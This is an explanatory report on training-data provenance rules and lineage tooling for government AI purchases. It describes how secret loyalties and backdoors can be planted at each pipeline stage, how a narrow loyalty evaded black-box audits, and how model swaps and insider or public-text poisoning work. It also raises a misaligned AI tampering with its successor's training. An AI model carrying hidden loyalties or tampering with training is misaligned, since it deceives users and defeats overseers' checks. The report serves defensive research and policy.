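# Training-data provenance and pipeline records for AI bought by governments

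## Secret loyalties and how a model is trained

Training-data provenance is the record of where the data behind an AI model came from, when it was obtained and from whom. Copyright holders, privacy regulators and scientists have wanted such records for years. Governments now have a security reason to want them too, because they buy models from a handful of vendors and use them for intelligence analysis, policy research, software and military work. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

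A finished model is a file of many billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the model was trained to do. If someone secretly trained it to favour a person, a company or a foreign state, the buyer might never find out. One proposed safeguard is to make vendors document the origin of all their training data and log each step that turns the data into a model. Whether that helps depends on what an attacker would want to insert and where in the process.

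### Loyalties and backdoors

A secret loyalty is a trained-in disposition to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, while hiding this from users and overseers. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) counts hostile states and executives at AI companies among the possible principals. It sets aside loyalties that the vendor states openly, for example in a published specification of how the model should behave, because public scrutiny and market pressure may be enough to deal with them. It also sets aside models that develop bad behaviour by accident during training, because they have no principal. Outsiders can find it hard to tell such accidents from secret loyalties. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions.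 xAI called this unintended, but a deliberate loyalty might have looked much the same.

A backdoor is simpler. It is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until it detects a certain visual marker, and then fails to engage the target. The attacker chose both the marker and the failure in advance.

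A secretly loyal model serves a hidden principal, as when a foreign ministry's drafting assistant works for a neighbouring state without having been told which memos to distort. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, such a model needs some representation of who the principal is and what the principal wants, and it must be able to spot an opportunity, weigh the risk of discovery and choose a suitable action. It might drop one caveat from a summary of troop movements and then behave normally for a month. Tools that detect backdoors by reconstructing the trigger may fail here because there may be no fixed trigger to reconstruct. However, the list of plausible principals is finite, which helps defenders. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 people if the list includes every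 insider with access to training infrastructure.

Many cases fall between the drone and the drafting assistant, so Kwon and colleagues sort them on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth is the range of conditions that activate the loyalty, from one narrow trigger to the model's own continuous reading of its situation. Action breadth is the range of actions the model may then take, from a single pre-specified act to whatever it judges useful to the principal. The drone is narrow on both scales, and the drafting assistant is broad on both. A password that turned an ordinary assistant into an agent of the neighbouring state would combine narrow activation with broad action. A coding model that inserted the same kind of flaw into any software that looked American would combine broad activation with narrow action.

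At least one real model already behaves outwardly like that coding model. In May 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on five coding models, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. The prompts described the user as a developer for a US defence contractor, a Chinese entity or a Russian defence contractor. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) reports that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was the American contractor. Either a planted backdoor or an accident of the training text could produce such a gap. The gap alone doesn't show which, so an investigator would want to see the training data.

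Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a loyalty in the middle of the range. They took three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, and trained them further on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In some, the user held extreme views that would help a certain politician if acted on, and the assistant encouraged the user to act. In the others, the user didn't express such views or the politician was different, and the assistant refused. All three models learned the loyalty, encouraging the user in about 70% of new test conversations of the first kind and in at most 1% of those that featured another politician.

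Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their inputs and outputs. With five standard techniques, they found nothing, even when they knew which condition triggered the behaviour. When they also knew the politician's name, their best result was 17%, from plain questioning of the mid-sized model. These models were small and their loyalty was crude, so the figures don't apply directly to a frontier system, but they suggest that a ministry could test a model for some time and learn little.

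The same experiment suggests roughly how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Poisoned data means training examples that someone adds to a dataset to give the model behaviour its developer or buyer did not approve. Lamerton and Roger trained a fixed-trigger backdoor for comparison, and the model learned it almost completely in under a thousand samples. It learned the loyalty more slowly. Other researchers have planted simple backdoors with about 250 documents. If broader loyalties need still more data, an inspector would have more poisoned examples to find, but how many more is an open question.

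It is one of several on the agenda that Kwon and colleagues propose, which has five directions:

- building test models with known loyalties, spread across both scales
- measuring how well existing defences work on them
- finding out which ways of planting a loyalty are practical, including attacks that split the poison over several training stages
- checking whether backdoors survive the training that produces safety classifiers, the models that screen other models' inputs and outputs
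- learning whether anyone can detect a loyalty from a model's internal workings afterwards, and remove it

Much of this work starts from a finished model. Provenance records start from the other end, with what went in.

### From crawl to release

Developers make a language model in stages, and the set of people who can slip something in changes along the way.

The first step is collecting raw text, most of which comes from a crawler, a program that downloads public web pages one after another. Many developers use Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of billions of pages, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a standard source. Some vendors also run their own crawlers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* says that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, data from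 users who opted in, and data it generates itself. Anthropic's *Model training notice* says its crawler does not access password-protected pages, but that leaves nearly everything people publish openly. A stranger with a website or a firm that sells datasets can therefore add to the raw data without asking.

Developers then filter the data. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a typical sequence for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (word fragments). Its developers blocked known malicious domains, kept only pages that a classifier confidently recognised as English or Chinese, and ran another classifier to catch prohibited content. They also removed near-duplicates and used two specially trained models to filter for quality. If an outsider posts the same text on a thousand sites, deduplication removes most of the copies. The outsider can't control what survives, and Banerjee and Aarne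 call the tactic "spray and pray". But staff can change the filters themselves, and an engineer who replaces one with a weaker version can let poisoned pages through without adding a single document. Because some filters are trained models, whoever supplied their training data also influences which pages are kept.

Data mixing sets how much web text, code and mathematics a model trains on, and in what order. The developers of SmolLM3, one of the models that *Agentic Large Language Models* covers, varied the mix over three stages and 11.2 trillion tokens. Staff can add new sources at this step, including text written by another model. They can also do harm without adding data, because raising the weight of a small source makes the model train on it many times.

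In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, and the training software adjusts its parameters slightly after each batch of text. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model, divides this work into a main run, a "midtraining" run and a run that extends the length of text the model can handle. Each run gives an attacker another opportunity to insert data. Once a run begins, the outsider's text is either in its data or not, and only engineers with access to the training systems, or anyone who has stolen their credentials, can still change that data.

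A pretrained model only continues text. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant by training it on example conversations, which come from contractors, labelling firms, staff and other models. These datasets are far smaller than the web crawl, so a single contributor has more influence on the model. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes putting all the examples into a common format, filtering them for valid structure and correct answers, and using trial runs to choose the mixture. Such checks catch mistakes, but a correct answer containing a hidden pattern would pass. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that vendors vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web data, because they expect attacks from the public internet and may underestimate the risk from their own insiders.

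In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error instead of from examples. It attempts tasks, and a scoring rule rewards the better attempts. The material to watch is the tasks, the scoring code, any human ratings and the model's own attempts. Whoever writes the tasks or the scoring code can change what the model learns. Users can also change it slightly if the vendor trains on their feedback. For example, a coordinated group could prompt the model to give slanted answers and then give each one a thumbs-up.

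At release, the vendor copies the model's finished parameters, or weights, to its servers. No training data enters at this stage, but an attacker with access to the servers could replace the approved weights with a separately poisoned copy. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap. The records would still describe the approved model accurately, but that model would no longer be the one in use.

### Who could plant a loyalty

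An outsider who plants public text has the easiest access but the least control. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, that this text went into the training of DeepSeek R1, and that users could bypass the model's safety guardrails as a result. An earlier post by Banerjee describes a different case, in which Pliny's guardrail-breaking prompts on the social network X accidentally had this effect on Grok 4. The post found no evidence that Pliny had been poisoning repositories on purpose. The two accounts do not fit together easily, and neither involves a secret loyalty. At most, they show that public text can leave a working trigger in a commercial model.

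A data supplier can have a direct role in training a model while working outside the vendor's own systems. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly from the labelling firm Surge AI, listing websites that gig workers should use or avoid while helping to improve Claude's answers. The spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider flagged it. The article reports exposure, not tampering, but a list like that helps shape a model.

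An employee can study the filters and write poisoned data that passes them. The employee may also be working for someone else, such as a state. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers, and states can recruit insiders.

The vendor's senior executives have even more room to plant a secret loyalty, because they can often override security controls and can pass off unusual access as business need. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* treats leaders within AI projects as the greatest risk. Any record-keeping scheme is hard to apply to them because they also control the records.

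A misaligned AI, meaning a model that has aims its developers didn't intend, could also tamper with its successor's training. AI companies use their models to write code and want them to automate AI research, which would give such a model the opportunity. A model that had a secret loyalty could pass it on in the same way.

The last possible principal is an official of the buying government. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* includes senior officials in the US and allied governments among the principals worth testing for. An official could pressure the vendor or, where an agency supplies its own documents and examples for a custom version, add to the fine-tuning data directly. In that second case, the customer asking for the record would be the one with something to hide.

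### What to ask of a record

For a newspaper article in a training set, provenance means the web address, the date of download and the crawler or seller that delivered it. Lineage means the recorded steps that link the article to the finished model: which version of which filter it passed, which dataset it joined, and at what point in which training run it was used. If a model generated the text, Banerjee and Aarne want the record to include which one.

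Two tools from cryptography tie such entries to actual files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one comma changes the fingerprint, so anyone who has the original fingerprint can check whether the file is still the same. Unlike a hash, a digital signature identifies the signer, who computes it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. Neither tool shows whether the contents are safe, since a vendor can sign a poisoned dataset as easily as a clean one.

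A buyer therefore needs to know whether a record exists, whether it is unaltered and complete, and whether what it lists is harmless.

Buyers often cannot see a record of how a model was trained. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) points out that even developers who publish their weights frequently leave out the exact data mixture, the filtering pipeline, the training order and the logs. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's undisclosed third-party datasets only as "covering diverse domains and content types", though a vendor's own files may be much more detailed than its public summary.

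Hashes and signatures can show that a record is unaltered, provided someone outside the vendor's control kept the earlier fingerprint. Completeness is harder to prove, because a signed list of files cannot show whether any files were left off. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends for this reason that companies track all training data in a tamper-proof way, and says that defences without such tracking will probably fall short eventually. It also says that frontier companies probably do not yet reliably prevent model swaps.

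An accurate record of training data also doesn't establish that the data is harmless. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers prompted one model to prefer owls and had it write out sequences of numbers. When they trained a second model, built on the same base, on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too, even though a complete and accurate record of the dataset would list only numbers.

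## What governments ask vendors to document

The rules in force in the United States, the European Union and California fall well short of requiring a full record of a model's training data and pipeline. Most of them concern copyright, political bias or the safety of the government's own data, and a vendor could comply with all of them while revealing little about how it trained its model. The most detailed text, a proposal for Pentagon contracts, apparently never came to a vote.

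### The Bynum amendment

Congress's annual defence act sets policy and authorises funding for most US defence activities, and members try to attach hundreds of smaller measures to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). For the 2027 act, Janelle Bynum, a Democrat from Oregon, submitted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would bar the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending a contract for anything that uses AI unless the contractor first handed over an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and hardware that make up an AI system. The contractor would also have to maintain the list so that it could deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

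For each dataset, the contractor would fill in twelve fields:

- its name, its location, and its version or date
- its supplier, its creator, its origin and its country of origin
- its lineage and its processing history
- its licence and how sensitive the data is
- an "integrity reference", which Bynum did not define but which is presumably a hash or something like it

Suppose a vendor fine-tuned a model on 40,000 example conversations from a labelling firm. The entry would name the firm and its country, describe how the vendor cleaned the file, and give a fingerprint of the result. If the Pentagon later learned that a foreign intelligence service had recruited someone at that firm, it could ask its contractors for updated lists and know within two days which systems had used the firm's work. Bynum seems to have intended this kind of lookup, because the list had to be detailed enough for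 the Pentagon to quickly assess newly discovered vulnerabilities and "integrity concerns".

The same form would reveal much less about web data. Bynum did not define a dataset either, so a vendor could enter a crawl of several billion pages as a single item with one supplier, one hash and one processing history. "Country of origin" has no sensible answer for such a crawl. If an outsider had planted a few hundred poisoned pages in it, the entry would give no sign of them.

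The software part of the list comes closer to a log of pipeline stages. It would include audit trails showing "who modified components, when, and why", and the approval steps for components in development, testing and production. If an engineer replaced a data filter with a weaker one, a trail that covered the filter would show the change and the engineer's name. But it is unclear whether a training filter counts as a component. The provision appears among others on who can use and access the system, so a vendor could reasonably read it as covering only changes to the finished product.

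Reinforcement learning is a clearer gap. Bynum named datasets used "to train or fine-tune" a model, and a vendor might list its reinforcement-learning tasks under that description. The scoring code, human ratings and the model's own attempts fit the description less easily, and a vendor that left them out would not obviously be breaking the rule.

The contractor is also often a different company from the developer. A consultancy that sells the Pentagon a planning tool built on another company's model would have to get the dataset details from that company. Bynum's text does not require the developer to supply them, so a developer with many other customers might refuse.

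Nobody would have to compare the list with the vendor's files. Bynum called for guidance on storing the lists, with strict access controls, digital signatures, hashes and central repositories. These measures would make it hard to alter a list after the government received it, but they would do nothing about a list that was false when it arrived.

The amendment apparently never reached the House floor. The House Rules Committee allowed debate only on amendments it had selected, and Bynum's is not among the floor amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. This need not mean that anyone objected to it, since submitted amendments were numbered past 1,300 and the committee selected about 320. One of those selected, from Representative Jackson of Texas, passed by voice vote. It directs the Secretary of Defense to issue voluntary guidance to help AI contractors reduce insider threats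 and espionage.

The House passed the whole bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Negotiators could in principle add a bill of materials to a final text.

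Friedman (2025), in *House lawmakers to mark up major defense policy bill*, reported that the House's draft of the previous year's act had already included a requirement for a software bill of materials for AI. The two main sections on AI security in the final act do not contain this requirement.

### What the 2026 defence act requires

Those two sections are 1512 and 1513, and the second matters more to vendors. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the Pentagon acquires, and then to change the department's purchasing rules so that contractors have to follow it. The framework must cover supply chain risks, including data poisoning, which few other binding texts on AI purchasing mention.

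Section 1513 does not require vendors to document datasets or log training stages. Its definition of AI technology includes the data used to develop a system, along with the source code, weights and training methods, so the Pentagon could use the framework to demand a record of every dataset. But it could also decide that encrypted storage and good passwords are enough.

Section 1513 lists insider threats among the risks, but the wording refers to the workforce of the Department of Defense. A vendor's engineer who slipped poisoned examples into a fine-tuning set would have to fall under the separate item on "adversarial tampering". The rest of the section is mostly about protecting AI systems from theft and break-ins, and an engineer with permission to change the training data can poison it without breaking in.

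Congress also told the Pentagon to build on existing schemes where it can, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which outside assessors inspect some defence contractors' security. The framework could therefore include a check by someone other than the vendor, which Bynum's amendment lacked. However, an assessor can confirm that only authorised staff can edit a dataset without examining what those staff put into it. The Secretary must also weigh any new requirement against how much it would slow AI development, which gives vendors an argument against detailed records.

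Congress set no deadline for the framework. The Pentagon had to update the congressional defence committees in mid-June 2026, 180 days after the act became law on 18 December 2025, but it did not have to publish the update. Contractors have nothing new to comply with under section 1513 until the department has finished the framework and put it into contracts.

Section 1512 governs the Pentagon's own conduct. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the department had 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for AI that addresses model tampering and supply-chain attacks and sets standards for auditing and monitoring. It also had to report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on its current practices, including the risks of using models from companies based in "foreign countries of concern". Such a policy could later lead the department to ask vendors for training records,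 but the section doesn't require them.

Section 6602, in the part of the act on intelligence agencies, brings data provenance into the rules for how those agencies develop and use AI. It too is directed at the government, so it would affect a vendor only through the terms an agency wrote into a contract.

### Political bias and the GSA clause

Civilian agencies buy AI under other rules. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what it called "woke AI" in the federal government. That December the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and management, turned the order into purchasing instructions in memo M-26-04. An agency that buys a large language model must write two principles into the contract: the model should be truthful and ideologically neutral.

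To help agencies judge whether a model meets those principles, the memo tells them to obtain basic documents, including a model card, system card or data card. A card is the developer's description of how it built and tested the model. Agencies that want more can ask what the developer did during pretraining and afterwards, but a vendor can answer in general terms, without listing datasets. The executive order also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. It permits exceptions for national security systems, which a hostile state would most want to influence.

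A secret loyalty to a politician would plainly violate a promise of neutrality, so the memo could give an agency grounds to cancel the contract if it discovered such a loyalty. But discovering one is hard, and a description written by the vendor is unlikely to help if the vendor planted the loyalty or doesn't know about it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, then wrote a standard contract clause for AI, publishing two drafts in 2026 before settling on a final version. None of the three versions appears to require a record of where training data came from, but the differences between them show what GSA was worried about and what it gave up.

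The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came closest to addressing secret loyalties. On request, a contractor would have had to disclose a model's known biases, including any that stemmed from "commercial, political, or personal considerations" or from "fraudulent/corrupt interests", which describes a secretly loyal model fairly well. But the duty covered only *known* biases, and a vendor's executive who had planted one would be very unlikely to report it. The contractor also would have had to hand over only "existing commercial documentation", such as system cards, so a vendor that had never recorded the sources of its data would not have had to start recording them.

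GSA did ask for detailed logs in that draft, but they concerned the government's data. A vendor would have had to log and justify each time a person looked at an agency's prompts or files. If the model searched the web or a database while answering, it would have had to give direct links to the material it used, with relevant excerpts. An analyst could then have traced a sentence in an answer to a news article the model had looked up, but not a slant the model had learned from a similar article during training.

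The first draft's bluntest provision would have banned foreign AI systems outright, including any component that a non-US entity had developed or controlled. To comply, a vendor would have needed at least a rough lineage of its product, such as whether it was built on a Chinese model, but not the source of the underlying model's training data. The ban also would not have stopped an American employee from planting a loyalty in an American model.

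In June, GSA published a revised draft that replaced some of the sourcing rules with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from US-incorporated companies and added trade-secret protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The trade-secret protections weakened the documentation duties, since vendors often treat the make-up of their training data as a trade secret.

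The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that it mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles". A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure its model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes the model more biased or less truthful, or weakens its safeguards. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and it can suspend use of the model at any time.

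Those tests are the main check in the clause, and they cover only outputs. The same kind of testing missed the loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models. A government benchmark might catch a model that praises one party in every answer, but it would probably miss one that acts on a loyalty only with a particular kind of user.

The final clause mentions training datasets in its definition of a "Fully Open Model". According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, this is a model whose architecture, parameters, code and training, validation and testing datasets are all open to public inspection. A prime contractor doesn't have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to the supplier of such a model, but the exception doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights. A developer who publishes everything therefore gets a small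 advantage, though one who keeps the training data private can still sell to the government. The definition doesn't require that anyone has inspected the data.

Another gap in the clause affects data suppliers. It covers subcontractors only if they handle government data, whereas the June draft assigned duties by role. Will quotes a comment from Nvidia's Bruce Andrews in favour of this approach: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That makes sense for preventing leaks of government files, but much less sense for preventing secret loyalties, where it matters who wrote the training examples. The clause would not cover a labelling firm that supplied a model's fine-tuning data a year before any agency bought the model, because the firm never handled government data.

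GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", which lets it apply the policy now and go through formal rulemaking later. The rulemaking will include another round of public comment, so the wording on training data could still change.

### Public summaries in Europe and California

The EU and California require vendors to publish some information about their training data, whether or not a government is the customer. Both were responding largely to writers, artists and others who wanted to know whether developers had used their work.

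Under the EU's AI Act, any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. The summary must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment, so it is broader in this respect than the Bynum amendment.

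The template divides data into public datasets, private datasets from third parties, web pages the company crawled, user data, synthetic data and other sources. A company must name its large public datasets but can describe many private ones in general terms. For crawled pages, it must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of text it took from them, though small companies can list fewer. It must also identify any commercially available models it used to generate synthetic data. In a case like the owl experiment, a reader of the summary would then at least learn which model had produced the data.

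An attacker could easily go unnoticed in such a summary, because poisoned data can work in tiny amounts and the thresholds leave out the smallest sources. If someone planted poisoned text on a few hundred obscure websites, those sites would fall well below the top 10% of domains. An insider could also put the same text in a private dataset that the company described only briefly. For copyright holders, the thresholds are a reasonable compromise, since a publisher with a large website will probably be listed.

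The Commission's AI Office enforces the duty and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. It can check whether a company has filled in the template properly, but the Act does not require it to go through the training data work by work. The Act also requires a more detailed technical file covering the data's provenance and how the company cleaned and filtered it. Regulators can request that file, but a ministry that buys the model doesn't receive it automatically.

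Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required any developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a high-level summary of its training datasets on its website. The summary covers the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected the data, how it cleaned or modified the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The law's definition of training includes fine-tuning but does not mention reinforcement learning.

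AB 2013 gives no agency the job of checking these summaries. It also exempts systems that developers build for national security, military or defence purposes and offer only to a federal entity. A custom model for an intelligence agency would therefore be exempt, but the commercial model it was built on would usually be covered.

### Voluntary guidance from security agencies

The strongest advice on record-keeping comes from security agencies, which cannot make vendors follow it. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance identifies three main risks: maliciously modified data, weaknesses in the data supply chain, and gradual changes in the data a system encounters.

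The agencies advise tracking where data came from in a signed database that records every change without overwriting old entries. They recommend digitally signing the original version of any dataset used in pretraining, fine-tuning, alignment or reinforcement learning from human feedback, and having anyone who revises it sign the revision. One stated purpose is to ensure that no single party can manipulate the data undetected, which would cover an engineer at the vendor as well as an outside hacker.

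This goes further than the Bynum amendment because signed revisions have to accumulate during the work, and a convincing set is much harder to invent afterwards. A contractor could compile Bynum's list at the end of a project from whatever notes it had kept. However, the agencies wrote the guidance for organisations that want to protect themselves. It includes no procedure for a customer to inspect the database, and a company whose leaders had planted a loyalty could ignore the guidance.

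Cybersecurity agencies in the G7 countries have also been trying to agree on what a bill of materials for AI should contain. Their work is voluntary too, but if a government copied the contents into a contract, vendors would face one list instead of several incompatible ones.

### How the texts compare

The Bynum amendment and the security agencies' guidance would produce the most useful records, but no vendor has to follow either. None of the texts mentions secret loyalties by name. Section 1513 and the guidance come nearest because they deal with poisoned data, while GSA dropped much of its language on bias between the first draft and the final clause. The table omits Sections 1512 and 6602 because they instruct agencies, not vendors.

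| Text | Binding? | Main concern | Level of detail | Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data | Must vendors log stages? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bynum amendment | No, apparently never voted on | Security flaws, tampering and origin | Dataset | Fine-tuning yes; reinforcement learning not named | Partly, through change history and approvals | Nobody has to |
| Section 1513 | Yes, once the Pentagon writes it into contracts | Theft, tampering and poisoned data | Not set | Not specified | No | Depends on the framework |
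| M-26-04 | Yes, for agencies buying language models | Political bias and accuracy | General description of the model | Agencies may ask about training after pretraining | No | The buying agency, from the vendor's documents |
| GSA clause, final version | Yes, in contracts that include it | Government data, accuracy and foreign control | No training-data record | No | No | The government may test outputs |
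| EU template | Yes, for models on the EU market | Copyright | Category, with some datasets and web domains named | Both | No | AI Office, without going through individual works |
| AB 2013 | Yes, with a defence exemption | Copyright, privacy and consumer information | High-level summary of datasets | Fine-tuning yes; reinforcement learning not named | No | No agency named |
| *AI Data Security* guidance | No | Poisoned and altered data | Dataset, with each revision signed | Both | Recommended for changes to data | The organisation itself |

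## How a lineage record is built, stage by stage

To follow the security agencies' advice and sign every change to its data, a vendor would need a standard format for the signed statements and a way to link them. Software companies have already built most of this, because they had the similar problem of showing which source code went into a program and who put it there.

### Manifests, attestations and links

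The record starts with a manifest, a list of the files in a dataset with their hashes and source details. If a vendor keeps its filtered web text in 50,000 files, the manifest has a line for each one. The vendor then hashes the manifest itself, which produces a single hash, usually 32 bytes long, that identifies the whole dataset. Changing one word in one file changes the manifest's hash.

A manifest describes data that is sitting still. Each time a step changes the data, the vendor adds an attestation, a signed statement that a named party carried out a named step on named inputs. For a run that removes duplicate pages, it would contain:

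- the hash of the manifest that went in
- the exact version of the code
- the settings, such as how similar two pages must be to count as duplicates
- the hash of the manifest that came out
- who started the run and who approved it

The hashes also link the steps. The manifest that deduplication produces is the input to mixing, so the same hash appears in both attestations. An investigator can trace a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, back to the crawl. The links form a graph with many branches, because a training mix draws on many datasets and a quality filter may itself be a model with its own training data. An investigator can also follow the links forwards. A talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, gave the example of finding every model trained on a poisoned dataset.

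The hashes stop matching if someone alters a file between two steps, but they still match if an engineer adds poisoned pages during a step, because the output hash covers those pages too. The attestation can still help because it records the inputs, code version and settings. Someone else can rerun the step and check whether they get the same output, provided the code gives the same result every time.

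That test fails if the attestation leaves out an input, and people who list inputs by hand often miss some. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) points to the same problem in ordinary software, where researchers used automated tests to find faulty build instructions in 31 open-source projects. A tool that records which files a step opens is safer than a list made by hand.

### What carries over from software

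The open-source framework in-toto checks that authorized people carried out a pipeline's steps in the planned order. The pipeline's owner first signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one and which outputs feed which inputs. Each step then produces its own signed record, and a checker compares the records with the plan. If an engineer sent unfiltered pages straight to pretraining, the checker would find that the pretraining input didn't match the filter's output.

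SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) focuses on how a single product was built. The platform that builds the software signs a file listing the inputs, so nobody has to trust the developer to write it. Google (2023) proposed adding training information to these files so that users could spot a model "trained on bad data". Progress has been slow, and in October 2026 a talk at an Open Source Security Foundation event (OpenSSF, 2026) still described AI models as outside SLSA, in-toto and software bills of materials.

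Training is much harder to repeat than a software build. An auditor who doubts a program's record can often compile the source code again and compare the results. Google Cloud notes that model training is long and resource-intensive, and Banerjee and Aarne add that it is non-deterministic, so the same data and code can produce slightly different weights. Even an auditor who paid to repeat a run couldn't just compare two hashes. For the training step, a buyer therefore has to rely more on whoever signed the record.

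SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for bills of materials, and a contractor could use either to write the list that Bynum proposed. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how a working group added AI and dataset sections to SPDX 3.0, with fields for a dataset's origin, supplier, collection process and preprocessing. CycloneDX treats a dataset as a component that can carry hashes and external references. *TAIBOM* (2025) objects that CycloneDX can't express how datasets relate to each other, or whether a developer used one for training or testing. It also says SPDX lacks a proper structure for tracking provenance, which seems harsh given the new fields. It proposes signing each dataset's entry and linking it explicitly to the training configuration and the finished system.

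A bill of materials can be valid and still prove little about the data. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) includes a CycloneDX template for a system that predicts cancer risk. The application and the model each have a hash, but the model's entry identifies its training data only in a text field, as "Cancer Registry Dataset v5" with an ID number. If someone replaced version 5 with an altered copy under the same name and number, that line would still look correct.

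Signing tools for finished models are more developed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a format that puts a manifest of the model's files inside an in-toto statement. A customer who downloads the model can then check that nobody has swapped the weights. But OpenSSF (2025) released its model-signing specification with training data sources still among the details to add later.

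### Recording systems and their overhead

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) went further in *Atlas*, building a recorder for whole pipelines while at Intel Labs. They designed it for companies that rent computing power from a provider they don't fully trust. A small program runs beside the pipeline and hashes everything that goes in or comes out. The pipeline runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor designed to keep out even the machine's operator, and the hardware measures the software loaded there.

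When a step finishes, Atlas signs the hashes and measurements with a key generated inside the sealed area. The record also includes the hash of each input's attestation, which links it to earlier steps. Atlas sends the record to an append-only log built on Merkle trees, which expose later edits. Before the next step uses a file, a verifier checks the signatures, the hashes and as much of the file's history as its policy requires.

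In preliminary tests by Spoczynski and colleagues, all this added less than 8% overhead to training. They were fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a model that ranks search results. They left training across many machines for future work and noted that hardware attestation was still difficult for GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. A frontier run uses thousands of these chips, so the 8% figure is weak evidence of the overhead a frontier vendor would face.

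*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) did not use the special hardware. Its platform acts as a neutral observer that runs the training itself. The customer uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings, and the platform trains the model, hashes the files and produces a signed CycloneDX bill of materials with an in-toto attestation. The record-keeping took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job on average, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

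To get that guarantee, they had to stop customers from running their own code, which could have falsified the record. The platform offers only a few approved kinds of training, a restriction that researchers at a frontier company would find hard to accept because they rewrite their training code all the time. It also records only the training step and doesn't yet link one bill to the next. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that "malicious but valid datasets" would get through.

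*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes similar checks for language models but still lists their overhead as something to measure. Any estimate of the overhead of a full record at frontier scale is therefore a guess, although hashing and signing look like a small part of it.

### One web page from crawl to batch

In December 2013 Common Crawl's crawler downloaded a page of basketball posts from the website of a radio station in Orlando, Florida. Common Crawl uses the page to explain its file format. Suppose the page later went through the pipeline that the developers of *Olmo 3* used, and survived to the end. A full record would contain roughly these entries:

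| Stage | Entry for the page | Detail at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Web address; 4 December 2013, 16:47 UTC; server's IP address; record ID; length of 73,873 bytes; hash | Hash, which is optional |
| Text extraction | Hash of the raw page, extraction software and version, hash of the plain text | Publication date |
| Filtering | Versions and thresholds of the filters, language score, result | Why other pages failed |
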